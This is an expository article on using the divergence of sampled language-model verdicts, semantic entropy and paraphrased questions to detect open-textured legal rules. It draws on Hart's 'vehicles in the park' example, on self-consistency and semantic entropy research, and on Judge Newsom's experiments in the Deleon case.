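# Divergence Among Sampled Interpretations and Semantic Entropy as Detectors of Open Texture in Rules

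## Open-textured rules and the idea of finding them by sampling

A rule has open texture when its words leave it unsettled how the rule applies to some possible cases, however carefully the drafters chose them. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in 1945, and legal theorists adopted it because courts keep meeting cases that a rule's drafters never imagined. A recent proposal is to find such cases with a language model. The model applies a rule to the same case many times, or interprets the rule in several ways, and a program measures how much the results differ. If they differ widely, the rule may have no settled answer for that case, or the model may be unreliable. The main difficulty is telling these two explanations apart.

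### Waismann's gold and Hart's park

Waismann's best-known example of open texture is gold. As Shapiro and Roberts (2019) recount it in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, chemists can define gold precisely by its spectrum, yet a substance might turn up that passes every chemical test for gold and also emits a new sort of radiation. Nothing anyone has so far said or done with the word settles whether that substance is gold. Shapiro and Roberts say that a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P holds of *a*. Chemists could amend the definition once the radiating metal appeared, but the amended version would still leave other, unforeseen cases undecided.

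The legal version comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers automobiles, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that general words need a "core of settled meaning" for people to communicate with them, and that around this core lies "a penumbra of debatable cases" that share some features with the standard instance and lack others. In the penumbra, whoever applies the rule has to make a decision that does not follow from the rule's words.

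Hart borrowed Waismann's term three years later, in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law*, and explained why no drafter can avoid the problem. Drafters do not know all the possible combinations of future facts, so their aims are incomplete too. A council that bans vehicles for the sake of peace and quiet has not decided how much quiet to give up for children with an electric toy car, because the question never came up. Canons of interpretation, the maxims by which lawyers read statutes, reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, because they also consist of general words.

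On any sensible reading, the rule "No vehicles in the park" bans delivery trucks and does not apply to sleeping bags. An electric scooter is harder to classify. It has a motor and carries a person at some speed, like an automobile, but it is also small, light and nearly silent. Nobody who wrote such a rule in 1958 had electric scooters in mind, and a reader who knows the rule and every fact about the scooter can still decide either way.

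Scholars disagree about whether Hart and Waismann meant the same thing by "open texture". Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Waismann was describing words that are clear in actual use but could become unclear, while Hart's examples look more like ordinary vagueness in legal rules. Bicycles, for instance, were already familiar when Hart wrote about them in 1958. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, rejects the further claim that law has an open texture beyond that of its language. A language model receives only the words of a rule and a description of a case, so the sampling method can be tested without settling either dispute.

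### Ambiguity, vagueness and contestation

People call a rule "unclear" for several different reasons, and the remedies differ.

A term is ambiguous when it has a few distinct meanings, and the remedy is to pick one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Ambiguity in rules is usually less obvious. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm.

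Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Tall" has one meaning, but no particular height at which it starts to apply. A drafter can stipulate one, and Shapiro and Roberts suggest agreeing to count a man as tall if he is at least 1.835 metres tall.

Waismann wrote that "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot", because nobody knows in advance where the next gap will be. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother". The word was not vague, but then medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and another to bring it up, and the word's meaning did not settle which of them is the mother. The distinction between vagueness and open texture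 is somewhat disputed. The article *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects to Waismann's account of open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and Shapiro and Roberts decline to say whether either is a kind of the other.

Contestation exists when competent readers who know the rule and the facts reach different verdicts, each with defensible reasons. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) retells the standard example, from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's reply to Hart, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is as much a vehicle as the delivery truck is, so it is not a borderline case of the word. A reader who goes by the text will keep it out, but one who asks what the rule is for may well let it in.

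So contestation can arise where the words are clear. Conversely, a case that no drafter foresaw may get the same answer from everyone. Open texture concerns all possible cases, including those nobody has thought of, but a sampled model can only give verdicts on the cases it is given. The spread of those verdicts could directly track contestation, but any conclusion about the rule's open texture needs a further step.

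Research on people offers some encouragement for the idea. In experiments from the 1970s that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites, people agreed that a car is a vehicle, but they disagreed with each other and with themselves about whether an elevator is one. *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) found that the way people interpret rules also varies both within and between individuals. Participants let moral purposes affect their interpretations in conditions that favoured a spontaneous judgment, and kept closer to the text in analytic conditions. If one person's repeated answers help show where a category is fuzzy, one model's might too, although a model's answers also vary for reasons that have no human counterpart.

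### Why a model's verdicts vary, and how to count the variation

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and outputs a probability for every possible next word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", for which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one word, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

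If the program always takes the most probable word, repeated runs should come out the same. Usually, though, it draws each word at random in proportion to the probabilities. Two runs on the same question can then diverge at the first word that has several good alternatives, and each run continues from the words it has already chosen. When asked about the scooter, one run may start from the motor and another from the lack of noise, and these starting points may determine their verdicts.

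A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most probable word. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture gives the formula:

P_T(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

Here s(w) is the score that the network assigns to the word w, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the words w′ that could come next. A low T sharpens the distribution and a high T flattens it. Suppose the next word is the verdict, and at T = 1 the model puts 70% on "vehicle" and 30% on "not a vehicle". At T = 0.5 the split becomes about 84 to 16, and at T = 2 about 60 to 40, even though the park rule hasn't changed. The amount of disagreement therefore means little unless the temperature is reported, and comparisons between cases must use the same temperature.

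To compare cases, researchers need a number for the spread, and the usual one is entropy. It measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the answers, p is the share of runs that gave each one, and entropy is measured in bits. If a model judges a case ten times and all ten runs agree, the only share is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the entropy is 0 bits. If five runs go each way, each share is 0.5 and its logarithm is −1, so H = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit, the maximum for two possible verdicts. The score rises unevenly between these extremes. The first dissenting run raises it from 0 to 0.47 bits, and a 7–3 split scores 0.88.

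Ten runs are also a small sample. A model that answers "vehicle" with probability 0.9 will give the same answer in all ten runs about 35% of the time. Entropy over verdicts does not reflect the reasons for them, so ten runs that exclude the scooter on incompatible grounds score 0, just like ten identical runs. For free-text answers, researchers group answers with the same meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, which gives semantic entropy.

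### Two sources of spread

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, when more than one answer is correct or defensible. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes it to variation in the true answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model lacks or has learned wrongly, and more data or a better model can reduce it, as *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

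Suppose a model splits 5–5 on the scooter because both verdicts are defensible, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose it also splits 5–5 on the sleeping bag, even though no competent reader is in doubt about that case, because of a flaw in the model. Both cases have an entropy of exactly 1 bit, so entropy does not distinguish them. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) raises this objection to methods that estimate ambiguity from a model's answers. The answers reflect both the question and the gaps in the model's knowledge, so they can be a misleading sign of whether the question is ambiguous.

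The division is less clean than the definitions suggest, and *The Origins of Stochasticity* calls it too crude for language models. Goloburda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Don't You Know?* that a person who asks an ambiguous question can remove the ambiguity by explaining what they meant, even though textbooks describe aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. Similarly, the council could remove the doubt about scooters by adding "including electric scooters" to the park rule. The doubt is irreducible only for a reader who has to take the rule as it stands, as a model does when asked for a verdict.

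### The hypothesis and the two ways it can fail

The hypothesis to test is that divergence is high on contested cases and low on settled ones. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) state the first half in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, where they write that models are more likely to disagree about whether someone has complied with a rule when it contains interpretive ambiguity. Using disagreement to detect ambiguity requires the second half as well, that models rarely disagree when the rule is clear.

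The detector raises a false alarm when the model's answers vary on a settled case, as when ten runs split 6–4 on the sleeping bag because of chance in the sampling or the format of the question. It misses a contested case when the model's answers are unanimous, as when all ten runs exclude the scooter.

There is reason to expect some of each. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on questions of ordinary meaning in law and found failures of robustness and, at best, a moderate correlation with human judgments. Later results are better. *Speaking of Language* (2026) found that leading models are less sensitive than small ones to how a question is framed, though they still sometimes give an implausible answer when they must answer yes or no. Stronger models should therefore raise fewer false alarms.

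That does not reduce misses, and the evidence on misses is more worrying. Goloburda and colleagues built 539 matched sets of three factual questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, another had several, and the third lacked the context needed to answer it. They ran 16 uncertainty measures on five models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1 from 2025. Uncertainty scores rose when a question had several right answers but fell, in every family of measures, when context was missing. The scores therefore indicated more confidence on the questions that nobody could answer as written. Adding those questions to the single-answer ones cut the performance of semantic entropy from 0.589 to 0.444, on a scale where 0 is random ordering and 1 is a perfect ranking of good answers above bad.

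These were trivia questions and the models are no longer current, so the result does not carry over directly to rules. It does make the scooter question hard to predict. That question has two acceptable answers, which should raise the spread, but it also depends on a word that gives too little information, which should lower it. Only tests on rules can show which effect is larger.

### Why a usable signal would matter

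Written rules now govern AI systems, which also apply such rules to people. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own responses using written principles, and He and colleagues note that one of these principles is to choose the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". Online platforms use models to decide what counts as "hate speech". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe judges who have consulted models about the meaning of legal terms, and an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts".

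Disagreement in such settings is common. Nadeem, He and colleagues report in *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI* that for 20 of 56 constitutional rules, a panel of models lacked consensus on more than half of the scenarios tested. Some of this disagreement presumably comes from the rules and some from the models, but the count alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

Formal proof cannot settle these cases either. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes formally verified law as a training signal for legal AI, but for open-textured questions it limits verification to an argument's structure, checking whether it addresses every required factor in the right order, with valid links between the steps. Arguments for and against admitting the scooter could both pass, so someone still has to choose. A system that could recognize such cases could decide clear ones, like the trucks and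 sleeping bags, itself and refer the scooters to a person.

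## Asking the same question many times

Researchers first asked a model the same question many times to get more correct answers, and later to detect made-up facts. Both uses assume that each question has a correct answer. The scooter question may not have one, so anyone who applies the method to rules has to reconsider how to interpret the results.

### Self-consistency

In 2022 the usual way to get a language model to solve a word problem was chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt contained a few worked examples, and the model wrote out its reasoning before giving an answer. It produced a single chain of reasoning by always taking the most probable next word, so one early slip could ruin the result. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many chains at random instead. A program extracts the final answer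 from each chain, ignores the reasoning and returns the most common answer. For m samples with answers a₁ to aₘ, it returns the answer a that maximises

Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i gave the answer a, and 0 if it gave any other.

Wang and colleagues drew 40 chains per question. The accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The other models they tried also improved, and five or ten chains gave most of the gain.

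The share of samples that agree on the most common answer can also serve as a confidence score. If 36 of 40 samples end in the same number, the score is 0.9. On GSM8K, accuracy was higher when this score was higher, so Wang and colleagues suggested treating low agreement as a sign of model uncertainty.

Their explanation is that sound chains of reasoning tend to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. They are considering problems where different ways of thinking lead to a "unique correct answer". On a contested case, two sound chains can reach different verdicts. The majority vote then returns the more frequent verdict and discards the minority verdict, which a detector of open texture needs. The agreement score can still be calculated when the questions are about rules instead of arithmetic, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that some of the chains contain a mistake.

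### Semantic entropy

Voting works only if a program can tell when two answers match, which is easy for numbers and hard for sentences. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) addresses this problem with semantic entropy.

Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers to the same question from one model, then group the answers that mean the same thing. They count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true too. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" pass this test in both directions. A smaller language model checks for entailment. Its input includes the question along with each answer, because the word "Paris" makes no claim on its own. The researchers labelled 300 answers by hand, and the model's judgements matched their labels 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

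The third step is to add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and the fourth is to compute the entropy over the groups:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in group c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over the groups c

Here x is the question, and p(s | x) is the probability of the whole answer s, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive words. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If these count as three different answers, the entropy is 1.36 bits. Grouping the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits, which better reflects that the model is fairly sure of the capital.

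Not every provider reveals word probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore added a discrete version that only counts samples. If n of M answers fall into group c, then

p(c | x) ≈ n / M

They found that the discrete version, the one anybody can run on a commercial chatbot, performed about as well as the full formula. Wang and colleagues had noticed something similar. Weighting each vote by the probability of its chain barely changed PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, from 74.4% to 74.1%, because the model gave its chains similar probabilities.

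Farquhar and colleagues built the method to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one, although the instructions were identical. They excluded errors that a model makes consistently because it learned something false, since repeated sampling cannot expose them.

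The main test covered five sets of questions, on trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic. Six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all from 2023, answered each question ten times for the entropy calculation and once more at a low temperature to produce the answer that was graded. The researchers scored each method by AUROC, here the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which counts differences of wording, and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true. The discrete version of semantic entropy also outperformed the other methods on 150 factual claims that they extracted from biographies written by GPT-4.

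These results were good for the time, but each depends on a reference answer, which contested cases lack. Farquhar and colleagues also state that they do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, so a score of 0.790 at finding wrong answers does not measure how well the method finds ambiguous questions.

### Verdicts and reasons

Suppose ten runs on the electric scooter come out like this:

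| Verdict | Reason given | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | It has a motor and carries a person | 4 |
| Banned | Its speed endangers people on foot | 2 |
| Allowed | It is nearly silent, and the rule protects quiet | 3 |
| Allowed | It is small and light, like roller skates | 1 |

A program that looks only at the verdicts sees a 6–4 split:

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits

That is almost the maximum for two verdicts. Grouping the same runs by reason gives four groups, with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and an entropy of 1.85 bits out of a possible 2.

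Each reason in the table supports only one verdict, so the 1.85 bits divide exactly into two parts. Disagreement about the verdict accounts for 0.97 bits. The other 0.88 bits is the average disagreement about reasons among runs that reached the same verdict. If a report gives only the total, a reader can't tell whether the runs disagreed about the verdict on the scooter or reached the same verdict for different reasons.

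For yes-or-no verdicts, semantic entropy adds nothing to self-consistency. Entropy falls steadily as the majority's share rises from a half to one, so the two scores rank any list of cases in the same order. Grouping answers by meaning matters only when they are longer than a verdict.

Longer answers can show that runs interpret a rule differently even when they reach the same verdict. Suppose all ten runs ban the scooter, but five read "vehicle" as anything on wheels that carries a person, and the other five read it as anything with a motor. The entropy is 0 over verdicts but 1 bit over readings. Both readings ban scooters, but only the first bans bicycles. A researcher who collects only verdicts would miss this difference unless they thought to ask about bicycles.

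Samples can agree on a verdict even when the reasoning behind one of them is bad. Wang and colleagues asked PaLM whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. Two sampled chains correctly answered no, and the vote counted them equally, although one supported its answer with population figures that the researchers acknowledge were inaccurate.

Grouping by reason has the opposite weakness, because a settled case can have several good explanations. Ten runs on the delivery truck will all conclude that it is banned, but half may mention its engine and half its weight, which scores 1 bit on a case that nobody disputes. The strict two-way test for equivalence makes this worse. It puts "it has a motor and goes fast" and "it has a motor" in separate groups, because the first entails the second but the second does not entail the first. Farquhar and colleagues ran into this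 problem when LLaMA 2 answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. Their program treated these as different meanings and wrongly reported a confabulation.

Contestation is defined by verdicts, so verdict entropy measures it more directly than entropy over the reasons does. The reasons are still worth collecting and scoring separately, preferably after someone has checked whether the groups of reasons contain rival readings of the rule or compatible remarks about the same reading.

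### Is the spread just a setting?

A sceptic can object that the experimenter creates the variation among samples by choosing the temperature. Suppose a model answers in one word and, at temperature 1, gives "banned" a probability of 80% and "allowed" 20%. The entropy of its answers rises with temperature, from 0 bits at temperature 0 to 0.32 at 0.5, 0.72 at 1 and 0.92 at 2.

At temperature 1, the formula divides the network's scores by one, which leaves the distribution exactly as the network computed it. Samples drawn at this temperature, with no other restriction, therefore estimate the model's own probabilities. Higher temperatures spread probability more evenly across the options, while lower temperatures concentrate it on the most likely ones.

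Truncation can hide minority verdicts even at temperature 1. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at that temperature but also used two common forms of truncation. At each step, the program sampled from only the 50 most probable words, and from only as many of those as it needed to reach a combined probability of 90%. Both words can still be sampled when the verdict is split 80–20. But when the split is 92–8, the first word reaches 90% alone, so the program never samples the second, and a model with 0.40 bits of uncertainty scores 0. Researchers looking for minority verdicts should turn truncation off.

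For a one-word verdict, researchers can also skip sampling and read the probabilities of the two answers from the network's output. Scher (2025), in *Beyond Words*, did this with GPT-4 Turbo on legal texts and considered it a more accurate measure of the model's confidence than repeated prompts. It removes sampling noise, but the two methods should otherwise agree, so a mismatch suggests that something else changed. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, describes a very small Qwen model that answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a word entropy of 0.000, then gave D, A, B, D and C in five samples, an entropy of 1.92 bits. Mudgal concludes that sampling reveals uncertainty that word probabilities miss. But the samples are drawn from those same probabilities, and a model certain of "D" would almost never produce that sequence, so the two measurements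 were presumably made under different conditions.

Past experiments used different temperatures because they had different aims. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy best predicted the errors of OPT, a 2022 model from Meta, at temperature 0.5, since higher settings made the answers more varied but less accurate. In tests on Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 made wrong answers look certain even more often. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning chains were right more often when their uncertainty fell at every step. It concludes that low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add noise, but the accuracy advantage of those chains varied irregularly with temperature, from 23.1 percentage points at 0.3 to 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0, so no setting was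 clearly the best.

For one-word verdicts, changing the temperature changes the entropy values but has less effect on how cases rank. If the scooter's verdicts split 80–20 and the truck's 99–1 at temperature 1, the scooter will have the higher entropy at every temperature above 0. But a fixed threshold, such as "refer anything above 0.5 bits to a person", would need to be reset whenever the temperature changed.

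The reply shows only that the spread comes from the model rather than the sampling settings. The model's probabilities depend on its training, and a different training run could have produced a 95–5 split on the scooter.

### When the model reasons first

Current models usually reason at length before they answer, and this moves the place where the variation arises. The probability of a verdict a is then an average over all the chains of reasoning r that the model might write:

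p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) p(a | x, r)

Suppose 60% of chains on the scooter focus on the motor and end in "banned" with probability 0.99, while 40% focus on the silence and end in "banned" with probability 0.01. The model then bans the scooter about 60% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. But within any single run, one verdict already has a probability of 99% when the model reaches the verdict word, so the entropy of that word is only 0.08 bits. The uncertainty was about which argument to begin with, and by then the model has already chosen one. Measuring that uncertainty therefore requires sampling the whole chain repeatedly, whereas with an immediate verdict one can read the probability of the verdict word.

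Experiments show the same effect. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning usually made models more accurate at answering questions about images, but it also inflated the probabilities of their answer words whether or not the conclusion was right, so those probabilities became a worse guide to errors. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that, on maths and logic problems, uncertainty declines during a chain of reasoning in much the same way for correct and incorrect answers, although in some stretches the two differed enough to help predict errors.

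Asking the model how sure it is does not solve this problem. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models often stated confidence above 85% when they were wrong, and that deeper reasoning made them more overconfident. When the models reviewed their own reasoning, stated confidence became more accurate for o3-Mini and DeepSeek R1 but less accurate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Sampling many long chains takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. *TrAC* (2026) takes one finished chain, prompts the model to answer again from it, and checks whether the answer stays the same. Combined with word-level uncertainty from the chain, this check predicted errors better than eight-sample self-consistency across five benchmarks and three model families. The method is promising for finding mistakes but less so for finding contested cases, because it learns from examples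 labelled right or wrong, and contested cases can't be labelled that way. A single chain about the scooter's motor may also support its own verdict well without mentioning the argument from silence.

Temperature also becomes harder to interpret because it now affects every word of the chain of reasoning, so no simple formula connects the setting to the split between verdicts. A higher temperature might bring in a neglected argument or just disrupt the reasoning, and the ranking of cases by how divided their verdicts are may change.

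### Small samples and better grouping

Most of these studies use only five or ten samples per question. If a model bans the scooter in 6 of 10 runs, a standard 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 31% to 83%. The model whose true split is 80–20 has an entropy of 0.72 bits, but in ten runs it will be unanimous about 11% of the time and score 0. About 12% of the time it will give the less likely verdict at least four times, which nearly always means a score of 0.97 or more. The same case can therefore look settled in one set of ten runs and contested in another, with no change in the model.

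The ten-run score also tends to be too low. Over many repetitions, it averages 0.64 bits for that model, below the true 0.72, because rare answers are often missing from a small sample and an answer that never appears adds nothing to the entropy. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirmed that discrete semantic entropy is too low at typical sample sizes and proposed a corrected estimator. The bias grows with the number of possible groups, so it affects scores over reasons more than scores over verdicts.

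*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure meant to account for the missing answers. In its example, a model is asked whose coronation a march by William Walton was written for, and five sampled answers fall into four groups. The sampled answers have a combined probability of 0.8 in one scenario but only 0.4 in the other, so in the second scenario the model would have given some other answer 60% of the time. Ordinary semantic entropy rescales the groups' probabilities to add up to 1 and comes to 1.55 bits in both scenarios. Evidential semantic entropy keeps the unobserved probability and spreads it over every possible answer, including an "other" category. The scores become 1.83 and 2.20 bits, correctly showing more uncertainty in the second scenario.

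The method also handles answers that differ in precision. "Queen Elizabeth II" entails "Queen Elizabeth" but not the other way round, so the program treats the first as a special case of the second, not as a conflicting answer. That would help with reasons such as "it has a motor" and "it has a motor and goes fast". In 40 experiments on LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models, the method beat ordinary semantic entropy and six other methods significantly more often than not. The margins were modest, with AUROC rising from 0.786 to 0.804 for the largest Falcon model on trivia questions. The method needs word probabilities and works only for short answers, so it does not suit a chatbot that writes a paragraph about the scooter.

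Kernel language entropy, which Alexander Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the yes-or-no test for equivalence with a degree of similarity between each pair of answers. It puts these similarities into a matrix and computes an entropy from the matrix's eigenvalues. For two equally common answers with similarity k, the eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. Unrelated answers (k = 0) score 1 bit, as before, and identical ones (k = 1) score 0. Two half-similar answers (k = 0.5) score 0.81 bits, whereas strict grouping would give them either 0 or 1. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues found no significant advantage for their own method over this one on models tuned to follow instructions.

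Both variants improve the measurement of spread among free-text answers, but they help little with yes-or-no answers. Those are already easy to group, and the obvious way to measure their spread better is to draw more samples.

### The Deleon queries

Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, tried repeated sampling on a legal phrase in United States v. Deleon (2024). A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, and the sentencing guidelines prescribe a harsher sentence if a victim was "physically restrained". Newsom agreed that precedent required the court to uphold the harsher sentence, but wrote separately to say that the precedent was wrong and to describe his experiment.

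Newsom had asked Claude for the ordinary meaning of the phrase twice in a row and was unsettled when the second answer differed slightly from the first. The judge then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same question ten times each, using a new chat every time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The 30 definitions differed in length, structure and examples, but according to Newsom they shared a "common core", since all of them required tangible force, through either bodily contact or some device. Newsom compared the variation to the answers people in the street would give and came to regard it as a virtue, though wildly different answers would have been a reason for doubt.

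This is semantic entropy estimated by eye, and the result depends on how the definitions are grouped. If all definitions that involve tangible force go in one group, each model scores 0 bits. Under strict two-way entailment, a definition that lists handcuffs, straps and restraining jackets belongs in a different group from one that lists only handcuffs. If all ten of a model's definitions differed in that way, the score would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Newsom's grouping is more sensible for a judge, but he made it by judgment rather than measurement.

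Newsom also asked for a definition and not a verdict, as the opinion points out. People who agree that restraint needs bodily contact or a device can still disagree about whether a pointed gun is such a device. Newsom thought the definitions favoured the robber, but a colleague in the same case counted five other federal appeals courts that require more than pointing a gun and giving an order, and four that read the guideline more broadly. The models' agreement on a definition did not reveal that dispute.

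The legal scholar Thomas Lee and the linguist Jesse Egbert draw the opposite lesson from repeated answers in *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*, a guest post on The Volokh Conspiracy. In 2024 they asked ChatGPT 100 times whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", a question from an earlier case of Newsom's. It answered yes 68 times, no 18 times, and that it could be under certain conditions 14 times. Lee and Egbert conclude that the answers are unreliable, because evidence of how people use a word should come out the same whenever someone checks it. They also reject the comparison with a street survey, because repeatedly asking one model with one set of training data gives "the opinion of the one", not "data from the many".

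They are right about the survey. Neither experiment shows that 68% of English speakers would call the trampoline landscaping, and a model's sampling probabilities have no built-in connection to shares of a population. But a detector of contested cases only needs the spread of answers to tend to be larger where competent readers disagree. Landscaping was a term in a real insurance dispute, and Newsom had found that dictionaries did not settle it, so the hypothesis predicts a divided result, but an unstable model would also produce one. Lee and Egbert's test has no control, such as 100 questions about whether planting a hedge is landscaping, so their figures fit both explanations.

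The entropy also depends on how the analyst counts their third category, "could be". It is 1.22 bits if "could be" is a separate answer, 0.68 bits if it counts as a yes, and 0.74 bits if it is dropped. The 14 conditional answers may be the most useful for this purpose, because they state explicitly that the verdict depends on something the question left out.

Later legal critics have mostly asked whether judges should rely on a model's interpretation. Miller's *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025) reviews Newsom's two opinions and finds widespread use undesirable for now, and *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for judicial chambers. Using a model only to flag doubtful cases is a smaller step, since a person would still decide them. But the flag must respond more to the rule than to how the question is phrased, and Lee and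 Egbert give a reason to doubt that it would. When they told ChatGPT that its first answer on the trampoline was incorrect and asked again, it switched from yes to no. Running an identical prompt a hundred times cannot reveal this sensitivity, because the wording never changes.

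## Rewording the question

A researcher can measure how much a model's answers depend on wording by keeping the rule and the facts fixed, asking the question in many different ways, and recording how much the verdicts vary. "Does the rule ban electric scooters from the park?" and "Under this rule, are people forbidden to bring electric scooters into the park?" ask the same thing, so a reader with a settled view should give both the same answer.

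### From paraphrase to number

A language model can write hundreds of paraphrases in minutes, but someone has to check that they still ask the same question. The two-way test from semantic entropy can be adapted for this, so that two questions match if any answer to one also settles the other. If the original question is whether the rule prohibits an electric scooter, "Is an electric scooter allowed in the park?" matches it, provided the program swaps yes and no when it counts the answers. "Is an electric scooter a vehicle?" doesn't match, because knowing that something is a vehicle may not settle whether the rule prohibits it. The truck on the pedestal, for example, is certainly a vehicle, yet readers disagree about whether the rule keeps it out.

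The model then answers each version. A yes or no carries little information, so the researcher can ask for a confidence from 0 to 100 instead. In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) asked GPT-4 what most policyholders would expect of a burglary policy, and it gave 90% confidence to the claim that the policy would pay for a proven burglary by an outsider. The model generates this figure as text, so the figure has a probability of its own. Grimmelmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 assigned a probability of about 0.54 to "90%" and 0.013 to "0%", with the rest spread over other continuations.

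A program can use that whole distribution instead of the one number that happens to come out. It weights each possible number by the probability that the model would write it:

C(w) = Σ k · P(k | w) / Σ P(k | w)

Here w is the wording of the question, k runs from 0 to 100, and P(k | w) is the probability that the model answers k. Suppose for one wording about the scooter the model gives 90 a probability of 0.6, 70 a probability of 0.3 and 20 a probability of 0.1. The weighted confidence is 54 + 21 + 2 = 77, whereas the most probable answer is 90. The researcher repeats the calculation for every wording and compares the results. If the model reasons before it answers, the researcher instead has to sample the whole answer several times for each wording.

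A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to actual probability. Arbel and Hoffman advise against taking the numbers literally and prefer to compare a model's confidence on different questions. Comparing its confidence across wordings of the same question fits that advice, since a tendency to overstate confidence should affect every wording.

### A royalty contract and a loan

Arbel and Hoffman argue that courts could use models to interpret contracts. They tried paraphrasing the question because they worried about prompts that lead a model towards one answer. Their test case was Ellington v. EMI. In 1961 Duke Ellington agreed to split foreign royalties equally with a record company after outside firms had taken their fees. The company later used its own affiliates abroad and deducted their fees too. Ellington's grandson sued, and the dispute turned partly on whether "any other affiliate"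 covered affiliates that came into existence after 1961. New York's highest court held in 2014 that it unambiguously did not, while a dissenting judge found the contract ambiguous.

GPT-4 wrote 20 versions of the question from a seed question and the background of the case. Arbel and Hoffman ran each version ten times on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2, all models from 2023, at temperature 1 and without truncation. The most common answer was that the phrase included later affiliates, though Llama-2's answers were somewhat more favorable to the company's side.

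Their wording of the question may have favored that answer. It asks whether the phrase "naturally" includes only existing affiliates or "potentially" encompasses later ones, and it is easier to show that something is potentially covered. If the 20 versions kept that contrast, they all favored the same answer.

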